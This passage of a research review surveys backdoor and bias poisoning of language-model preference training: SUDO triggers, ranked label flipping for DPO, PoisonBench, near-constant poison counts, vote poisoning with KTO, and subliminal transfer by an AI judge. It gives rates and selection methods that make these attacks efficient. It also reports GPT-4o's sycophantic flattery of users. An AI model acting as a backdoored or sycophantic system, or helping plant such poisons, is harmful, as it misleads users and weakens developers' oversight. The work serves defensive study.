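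The trained model gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained model to 70% of test questions with "How" and to 54% of the others, where about 50% would mean no change. The average answer grew from 65 to 81 tokens (words or parts of words) with "How", and also grew without it, from 62 to 71. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful answers on "How" questions fell from 71% to 60%. A developer could see this drop by breaking down the test results by type of question, though "How" would hardly stand out in the prompts. "SUDO" is visible in the prompts but barely affects the ordinary test results.

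### DPO has no second stage

In DPO, the attacker's labels train the language model directly. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) repeated the "SUDO" type of attack on the same Anthropic comparisons, using DPO to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. It reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful answers.

The share depends on which comparisons the attacker poisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the clean data, then used the DPO score to rank the comparisons by how strongly this model favoured the honest choice over the rejected answer. They poisoned the comparisons at the top of the list. Flipping these comparisons produces the largest corrections early in training.

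The table shows two measures of harm on 200 test prompts for Llama 2 7B after five epochs. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how harmful the answers were when the prompt contained the trigger. A clean reward model measured the harm gap, which is how much worse the answer became when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random choice | GPT-4 rating, ranked choice | Harm gap, random choice | Harm gap, ranked choice |
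|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

When the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, rates of 0.5% and 1% had almost no effect, and the backdoor became clear only at 4% or 5%. Rando and Tramèr found about the same threshold for PPO, so the low figure for DPO comes largely from ranking the comparisons. Ranking by the gap in reward had not helped Rando and Tramèr much. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two-level structure of RLHF protects it against such efficient attacks.

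The number of epochs also matters. After two epochs at a rate of 0.5% with ranked choice, GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 answers at 2.1, hardly above the rating for random choice. Rando and Tramèr trained for one epoch in most of their runs, so the difference between 0.5% for DPO and 5% for PPO can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. Results also vary by model. On Mistral 7B, the ranked attack at 0.5% produced a harm gap of 1.6 after five epochs and reached 4.6 only at a rate of 1%.

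A hired rater would find it hard to carry out the ranked attack, which requires a cleanly trained copy of the model and a free choice among all the comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether an attacker could rank the comparisons using a different model. The lists for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, but those two shared 22% of the comparisons in the top 0.5%, so a ranking from one might help a little in attacking the other.

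A weaker DPO penalty (a smaller $\beta$) made the models easier to poison, as expected from the formula above, where a small $\beta$ magnifies differences in reward. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried the attack without a trigger, flipping labels to make Mistral 7B more harmful on all prompts. They needed to poison about 25% of the data even when they ranked the comparisons to choose which to flip, a share they call impractical, and about 50% when they chose at random. Without a trigger, the poisoned labels conflict with honest comparisons on every harmful topic.

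### The same method, with a harder aim

In a test from October 2026, Wu, Hong and colleagues found DPO much more resistant. They mostly study imitation training, in which the attacker supplies the answers that the model learns to copy. In that setting, poisoning rates of 2% to 10% produced the attacker's chosen behaviour on 82% to 100% of test prompts with the trigger, on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They then extended the attack to DPO, training Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already fine-tuned on Anthropic's data, for one epoch each.

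The trigger in this attack is a topic, artificial intelligence, and the attacker wants the model to express a negative view of AI when the user hasn't asked for an opinion. In each poisoned comparison, the chosen answer takes a negative stance and the rejected answer conveys similar information without it. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, DPO raised the share of new prompts about AI that got negative answers from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the gap between the two models may be partly due to chance.

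The models had learned the poisoned comparisons almost perfectly. After training, Pythia gave the negative answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the preference transferred poorly because DPO trains only the relative probability of two answers. For example, since any particular long answer is very improbable, the negative answer might start at a probability of $10^{-60}$ and the neutral one at $10^{-50}$. Training can satisfy the comparison by lowering the neutral answer to $10^{-65}$ and leaving the negative answer unchanged. The model then gives the negative answer the higher probability, but when it writes freely it produces a third answer, which may be just as neutral.

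This weakness of DPO probably matters less for an attacker who wants harmful answers in general. Pathmanathan and colleagues' poisoned comparisons make cautious answers to harmful requests less likely, and much of what the model could say instead complies in some form. A hostile remark about AI is a more specific behaviour, and making neutral answers less likely does little to produce it. The difference in training time may matter too, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with more epochs, and Wu, Hong and colleagues trained for only one.

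The two studies also measure success differently. Wu, Hong and colleagues report the share of answers that show the target behaviour. Pathmanathan and colleagues report an average rating. A rise from 2.3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale could mean that every answer got somewhat worse or that a minority became very harmful, so the two results cannot be converted into each other. Rando and Tramèr's main measure for language models, the drop in average score from a clean reward model, has the same limitation.

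### Biases without a secret trigger

An attacker may prefer a bias that affects ordinary users, who will never type a secret word. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asked. They tested 24 attacks, combining six targets (including Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell and refugees), two sentiments and two datasets. Their attacker injects complete comparisons, with poisoned answers written by another language model, PaLM 2, that closely resembled the good answers already in the data.

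The attack added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to the roughly 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences, a rate of 1%, and 2,000 to the roughly 44,000 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, a rate of 4.6%. It also poisoned the data for the imitation stage, at rates of 5.1% for Stanford Human Preferences and 2.3% for Anthropic's dataset. The headline figure of 1% therefore understates the share of poisoned data in the attack on Stanford Human Preferences. That dataset has many comparisons for each prompt but only one imitation example per prompt, so the same number of poisoned answers makes up a larger share of the imitation data.

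On Anthropic's data, the 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred a favourable mention of the target to the original good answer in 30.5% of test comparisons without poisoning and 95.2% with it. For unfavourable mentions, the figure rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. The model's accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the language model, FLAN-T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, using best-of-N instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the language model learned to imitate the highest-scoring answers. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the desired mention kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Favourable mentions were easier to plant than unfavourable ones. After the third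 round, at least 95% of the answers contained a favourable mention for all six targets on Anthropic's data and for four of six on Stanford Human Preferences. Unfavourable mentions stayed at 3% or less in five cases.

Best-of-N, like PPO, can only reinforce answers that the language model already writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if, after the imitation stage, the language model mentioned the target in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its answers. If each of 32 answers has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, there is about an 82% chance that at least one does and that the corrupted reward model can pick it. If each answer has a 0.5% chance, that falls to about 15%. An attacker who can poison only the reward model's data would therefore probably need a target that the clean model already mentions often. A clean reward model rarely picked the poisoned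 answers until they made up most of what the language model wrote.

A chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in 95% of its answers, even to unrelated questions, would raise suspicion at once. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not test this. Their attack also gives the attacker more control than any other in this section, because the attacker writes the answers and affects two stages of training.

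RankPoison in its basic form only requires flipping labels. Wang and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7B, using PPO and the roughly 330,000 harmlessness comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF. They flipped labels where the rejected answer was much longer than the chosen one, but skipped those whose flips would change the reward model's loss most, to keep the model safe. With 5% of labels flipped, the model gave longer answers than a cleanly trained one on 73.1% of test prompts, and its answers averaged 86 tokens instead of 63. Flipping the same number of labels at random among comparisons in which the longer answer had lost produced longer answers on 57.1% of prompts.

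The poisoning changed the reward model only modestly. The clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test comparisons and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%, so it had only stopped favouring shorter answers. PPO still made answers a third longer on average. Length varies in nearly every comparison, so honest raters supply evidence about it throughout the dataset, and malicious labels, at 5% of the data, could shift the reward model only part of the way towards favouring longer answers.

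The careful selection also limited the damage to safety. An external safety classifier flagged 7.4% of the clean model's answers as harmful, 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after random flips. When Wang and colleagues removed the filter that protects safety, the bias grew and the model gave longer answers to 82.4% of prompts, but the share of harmful answers rose to 16.7%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, RankPoison had no clear advantage over random flips.

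A bias towards a feature that is rare in the honest data seems easier to plant. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, and the trained model then used exclamation marks in 76.3% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for the clean model. As with "SUDO", the honest comparisons probably contained little evidence against the attacker's labels. They assumed that the attacker can see the whole dataset and choose freely which labels to flip, which no single rater can do. The attacker does not need a copy of the clean reward model to choose them, since a public safety classifier worked about as well.

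### Rates and outcomes side by side

Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor when human raters are replaced by automatic verifiers, which check answers to mathematics, science and coding problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted one with 200 poisoned prompts, by their count less than 2% of the training data.

| Study | Training method and model | Attack | Poisoning rate | Outcome |
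|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, Llama 2 7B | Flipped labels with "SUDO" | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 73% to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Flipped labels with "SUDO" | 5% | Harmful answers to all kinds of prompts with the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, Llama 2 7B | As above, with two epochs or a single topic | 3% | Weaker backdoor (two epochs) or one mostly limited to the topic |
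| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, Llama 2 7B | Flipped labels with a trigger, ranked choice | 0.5% | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for random choice |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues | DPO, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Negative view of AI, with the topic as trigger | 10% | Target behaviour in 30% and 7% of answers |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-N, FLAN-T5 XXL 11B | Injected comparisons that favour or disparage a target | 1% and 4.6%, plus poisoned imitation data | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
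| Wang and colleagues | PPO, LLaMA-7B | Flipped labels for longer answers | 5% | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO, LLaMA-7B | As above, with "How" as trigger | 5% | Longer answers to 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% without |
| Guo and colleagues | Automatic verifiers, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters | Poisoned prompts with a trigger | Under 2% | Harmful answers to 60–76% of harmful prompts with the trigger |

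None of the five studies of preference data attacked a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues reached that size in a supplementary test of RankPoison and said they could not afford to test larger models. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

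## Do larger models and larger datasets tolerate a larger share?

The thresholds in the last section, such as 0.5% for a reward model and about 5% for PPO, come from models of at most 13 billion parameters and a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Many developers now use larger models and more data. The same percentages apply in those cases only if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned comparisons rather than their number, and if larger models are neither easier nor harder to poison.

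### The same attacks on 22 models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) made the widest comparison of models, using DPO to train 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on poisoned comparisons. Both of its attacks used the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt as the trigger.

In the first attack, the attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to add the mention to the chosen answer in 3% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. In the second, the attacker wants answers to become less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. The researchers flipped the labels on 5% of the 61,966 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores these four qualities separately.

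The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over the four targets or qualities. The first measure is the percentage-point rise in how often answers with the trigger mention the target. The second is the drop in a separate reward model's score for the quality.

| Model family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Rise in mentions | Fall in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
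| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 8 and 54 | 16 and 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 and 14 | 37 and 82 | 24 and 29 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 10 and 15 | 13 and 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 11 and 9 | 20 and 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2 and 1 | 24 and 27 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 | 67 and 12 | 20 and 24 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that model size has a mixed effect, and this holds for planted mentions. In the label-flipping attack, however, the larger model lost more quality in all six model families. The way quality loss was measured may partly explain this, since a larger model may start with better answers and so have more quality to lose. Neither attack gives developers reason to expect that size alone will protect a model.

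Details of the attack often mattered more than the model. The same 3% of poisoned data raised Llama 2 7B's mentions of Trump by 96 points and its mentions of Tesla by 4. With Llama 3 8B and Tesla as the target, the trigger "What do you think?" raised mentions by 6 points, "please" by 7, and "SUDO" by 97. Fu and colleagues note that triggers that don't fit the surrounding text tend to work better. An attack can also work with triggers that weren't in the poisoned data. When the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and clean ones gave 2022 or 2023, Qwen-1.5-14B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 19, and it stayed there when test prompts gave 2026 or 2027.

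Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% in the first attack. They found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.4\,r - 7.4,$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. Each additional percentage point therefore multiplies the mentions by about four. The formula gives 0.06% of answers without poisoning, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues take the relationship as a sign that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically. For this model and target it points the other way, since a rate of 1% has almost no practical effect. The line also can't hold everywhere. For Trump and the same model, it predicts a frequency above 100% at a rate of 3%.

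These experiments can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned comparisons. The dataset stayed the same size, so a rate of 1% always meant about 1,600 comparisons.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) separated the two for a different kind of training data, the text used in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to continue text. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations. Javier Rando, one of the main contributors, had led the "SUDO" experiments on comparisons.

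The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50.

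With 250 documents, the attack succeeded on all four model sizes, with rises of more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share that the attacker needed fell about twentyfold while the number of documents stayed the same.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets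 of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and under 0.1% of the largest.

They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, a dataset a hundred times as large requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples for the same 80% success. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

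The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows, but it changes with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The backdoors made models write gibberish or change language, which is easy to learn, and the paper leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. In simulated safety training, between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly removed the one in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. This last limit matters less for poisoned comparisons, because they enter during the alignment stage itself and have less later training to survive.

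### Would comparisons behave the same way?

After a two-epoch PPO run, Rando and Tramèr took the opposite view, that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned comparisons. The run is weak evidence for this because it had both a lower rate and a lower number than the run that produced a stronger backdoor, so either could explain its weaker one. Its reward model was trained on about 1,280 poisoned comparisons, compared with about 2,130 for the other run.

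There is also a simple reason to expect that the number matters when a reward model learns a rare trigger. Suppose that honest comparisons have taught it to give harmless answers a lead of two points. Suppose too that it has a separate weight $u$, which adds $u$ points to the harmful answer when the trigger is present. Honest comparisons never contain the trigger, so they never change $u$. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each poisoned comparison raises it by $\eta\,\sigma(2-u)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The trigger cancels the honest lead when $u$ reaches 2, which takes about

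$$k \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\int_0^2 \left(1+e^{u-2}\right)du \approx \frac{2.9}{\eta}$$

poisoned comparisons. With a step size of 0.01, that is about 290, whether the dataset contains 40,000 comparisons or a million.

A real reward model has no such separate weight. Its parameters also affect how it scores ordinary prompts, so training on honest comparisons may gradually undo part of the poisoned comparisons' effect. Developers also often shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would reduce $u$ during the long gaps between poisoned comparisons. Both effects grow with the amount of clean data, so they would make the poisoned share matter again.

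PPO is a further reason to expect the share to matter, because it may train on only a sample of the prompts. Suppose a developer runs PPO on 50,000 prompts drawn at random from the comparison data, and 212 prompts in the data contain the trigger. If the data holds 42,500 comparisons, the trigger comes up about 250 times in training. If it holds a million, the trigger comes up about 11 times, and the language model has little chance to learn from the corrupted reward. The count stays constant as the dataset grows only if PPO uses every prompt. DPO trains directly on the comparisons, so the result for documents seems more likely to carry over to DPO than to PPO.

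Poisoned documents and comparisons also differ in that a document contains the exact text the attacker wants the model to produce, while a comparison only ranks two answers. The test by Wu, Hong and colleagues showed that a model can learn the planted ranking almost perfectly and still rarely write the planted kind of answer. An attacker who works through comparisons may therefore need more records to produce the same behaviour, even if that number does not grow with the dataset.

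The kind of clean data added may matter as much as the amount. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues increased the ordinary instruction data but always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the data that most directly countered the backdoor grew no faster than the poison. Adding a million harmlessness comparisons to a preference dataset would be a harder test for the poison, because every one of them trains the model towards safe answers. But clean data doesn't always weaken the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) held 600 poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed and added clean ones, using Gemma-3-4B among other models. Clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones could make the model show the planted persona more often, while models given general instruction data almost never showed it. These experiments also used imitation rather than preference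 learning, so they show only that the effect of dilution is less predictable than one would expect from the percentage of poisoned data.

For an attacker who wants to damage the whole model, the share of poisoned data remains the natural measure, because honest data on every topic counteracts the poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models this kind of damage, measured by how much worse a model predicts clean text, as a function of the poisoning rate. In its experiments with random corruption, larger models were more sensitive to a given rate. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a targeted attack on the worked reasoning that models learn to imitate, and it also reports more success on larger models.

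### Evidence from preference data

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) is the most relevant recent test on comparisons. It used the same harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr but newer models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. On the smallest model, the share of randomly chosen comparisons that were flipped and given a trigger had to reach 2%, or about 850 comparisons, before DPO produced harmful answers to every triggered test prompt. Poisoning only the reward model's comparisons caused no meaningful number of harmful answers after PPO, even at 5%.

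That second result is in tension with the 5% threshold for PPO. Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned data in the imitation stage, "out of simplicity", and said that the attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO needed poison in both stages. A rater who can affect only the comparisons may therefore need to poison more than 5% of the data, although the two studies also used different models and training settings.

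The attack on the imitation stage replaced some of 4,500 example refusals with harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. A backdoor from this stage alone almost never worked after clean preference training, but Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. When they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, the attack on DPO reached nearly 100% success with 1% of the comparisons poisoned instead of 2%, a reduction of more than 400 poisoned comparisons.

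Sanderson and colleagues varied the rate on a dataset of fixed size, so their results don't settle whether the rate or the number matters. Souly and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier attacks on preference learning, none of which had studied how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks on two datasets come closest to testing this, though not by design. The poisoning rate in the larger dataset was less than a quarter as high, yet favourable mentions dominated the model's answers for most targets there too. This fits the idea that the number matters, but the datasets differed in content, and the larger one received more poisoned comparisons and more than twice the share of poison in its imitation data.

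### What is at stake for a million comparisons

The two views lead to very different limits for a dataset of a million comparisons, roughly the size Lambert gives for Tülu 3. The table shows three results from the 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, scaled up to that size.

| Result | Poisoned comparisons in the experiment | Needed in a million if the share matters | Needed in a million if the number matters |
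|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model partly reversed (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 (0.5%) | 5,000 | 212 (0.02%) |
| Backdoor through DPO (Sanderson and colleagues) | about 850 (2%) | 20,000 | 850 (0.09%) |
| Backdoor through PPO (Rando and Tramèr) | about 2,130 (5%) | 50,000 | 2,130 (0.2%) |

If the number of poisoned comparisons matters rather than their share, a developer who considers anything below 0.5% safe would be allowing more than 20 times the 212 it took to corrupt the reward model. The safe percentage would also shrink each time the dataset grew. The single paid rater in the herbal supplement example supplied about three times as many comparisons as those 212.

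An experiment could decide between the two views by fixing the number of poisoned comparisons at 212, 850 and 2,130 and training with 10,000, 40,000, 160,000 and 320,000 clean ones. PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 330,000 harmlessness comparisons, is large enough. A second set of runs would fix the poisoned share instead. If the number of poisoned comparisons matters, the attack's success in the first set should stay level as the clean data grows, and if the share matters, it should fall steadily. The researchers would need to repeat each run with several random seeds and more than one model size, and to test both a rare word and an ordinary one as the trigger. For PPO they would also need to vary the number of training prompts separately from the size of the dataset, because otherwise a failed attack could mean only that the language model rarely encountered the trigger.

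## How much can a single user or a single AI judge change?

If the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share, one malicious rater among many thousands may be enough to corrupt the model, so the share of malicious raters is a poor measure of risk. A model can also learn the wrong thing with no malicious raters, if honest raters share a bias or the model's own answers lead them to reward one. When an AI model does the rating, a single judge may supply every label.

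### One account and a few hundred votes

Chatbots often ask users to rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues trained models on such votes with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that doesn't need paired answers. KTO makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. The main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion parameters. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

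An upvote can reinforce only an answer that the model gives, and it has almost no effect on one that the model always gives. If the model gives a false statement with probability $p$, the attacker can upvote it in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and the effect of each upvote is roughly proportional to $1-p$. The expected effect per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. The attack therefore relies on prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true or a false statement. In separate checks, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false statement 47% of the time, Zephyr 68% and OpenAI's GPT-5 43%.

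The first false claim was that an invented animal exists. Before training, the model chose this claim over a correct statement in 5% of cases. After training, it did so in 51% or 65% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version of the attack left the model choosing at about chance. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

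The attack was weaker on open questions. When users asked for code without a list of options, the model wrote the attacker's insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. But when the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even with 40% of the votes poisoned in sets of up to 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. For the open questions, Hillel and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth and trained for three epochs, because the higher rate risked making the model collapse. That higher rate may explain part of the attack's success on the two-option questions.

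They also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, where the corresponding figures were 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They describe these results as comparable to KTO's, but both figures are far below KTO's 51% to 65%.

For the financial news, Hillel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and ordinary votes separately, which the studies in the previous section did not do for preference data. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. If each ordinary vote came from a different user, the single attacker would make up about 0.01% of users but cast about 1% of votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes barely weaken the attack because they concern other subjects. These results support the view that the number of poisoned votes matters,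 but only for KTO and for questions with two options.

The attack works only if the developer trains the language model directly on users' votes, accepts hundreds of votes from one account on one subject, and does not filter out the unusual prompts. The researchers assembled the attacker's records themselves instead of collecting them through a live service. They did not test any deployed system, and they note that commercial ones may have safeguards.

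### Do users' votes reach a deployed model?

User votes have entered the training of at least one widely used chatbot. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

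Nobody attacked the system, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, with votes as one of several possible causes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, confirms that the company used such votes to teach its models and had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post says how many votes were used, how much weight they had in the reward, or whether there was a limit on how many could come from one account. The episode shows that users' votes can change a deployed model, but not how much a single user could change it.

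A vote's effect also depends on how training uses it. In KTO, an upvote directly raises the probability of the answer it refers to. OpenAI instead used the votes for one of several reward signals, so votes for a false claim would have to change that signal's scores enough to outweigh the others. Other developers keep votes further from training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes training models to predict thumbs-up votes and finding the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often voted at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and often skipped the vote when the model asked a useful clarifying question. The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

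Ordinary quality checks missed the sycophancy. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. A model altered by malicious votes could pass the same checks, particularly if only a few of its answers changed.

### Honest raters who make the same error

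Sycophancy is an example of correlated corruption, in which many raters err in the same direction without any being malicious. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found another example in votes on answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users rated conversations favourably even when the conversations could disempower them, for instance by weakening their judgement. Training on such votes could therefore reward answers that harm users in this way.

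Collecting more votes helps less when errors are correlated. If the errors of $n$ raters each have variance $s^2$ and every pair of raters has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If raters are uncorrelated, the variance shrinks towards zero as more are added. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand raters give about the same variance as five independent ones, and so do a million. With a correlation of 1, any number of raters gives the same variance as one.

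Training can also magnify a small shared preference. Suppose that 60% of honest users prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one, and that the starting model gives the agreeable answer 20% of the time. A reward model trained on these users' votes scores the agreeable answer 0.41 higher. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the exact solution for PPO then gives the agreeable answer more than 90% of the time. No rater in this example is malicious or mistaken about their own taste. The result counts as corruption only because the developer wanted the votes to measure something else, such as whether the answer serves the user's interests.

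### One judge for every label

An AI judge is the extreme case of correlated corruption. A thousand labels from the same model come from one rater, so if that judge is biased, the share of malicious raters is 100%.

OpenAI has described how a reward signal accidentally changed its models' behaviour. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often, because the signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that changes the style of its answers, favoured creature metaphors. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality in March 2026, then removed the signal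 and filtered the training data. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate.

Goblins are easy to spot once someone looks for them. A harder case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, published in March, tested whether a judge can pass on a trait through labels alone. One copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, continued lists of numbers, writing five versions for each prompt. A second copy acted as the judge and had an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal. The judge's score for a list was

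$$\log P(\text{list} \mid \text{animal instruction}) - \log P(\text{list} \mid \text{neutral instruction}).$$

The researchers marked the highest-scoring list as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trained the student on up to 30,000 such comparisons with DPO. They trained another student on the same comparisons with every label swapped, then asked both students about their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the student trained on the judge's original labels assigned the target animal a higher probability than the other student did. A figure of 50% would mean no effect.

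| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each list by its probability, biased by its instruction | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Picks one of two lists, biased by its instruction | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Picks one of two lists, biased by earlier training and its instruction | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Picks one of two lists, biased by earlier training only | 0% | 58% | 70% |

The first judge passed on a preference for cats and lions but hardly any for pandas. The researchers isolated its bias by reading its internal probabilities and subtracting the neutral score, whereas developers more often ask an AI judge to choose between two answers. When a neutral model biased only by its instruction made such choices, the trait did not transfer. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but their 0% for cats is odd, because it means that the student with swapped labels favoured cats more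 on every question. Each figure seems to compare a single pair of trained students, so chance differences in training may explain some of these results.

Judges whose bias came from earlier training passed on some preference for lions and pandas, but none for cats. In a second round of DPO, in which the trained students wrote new lists for the judge, the difference between the two students shrank for all three animals. The difference grew only when the researchers used imitation training instead.

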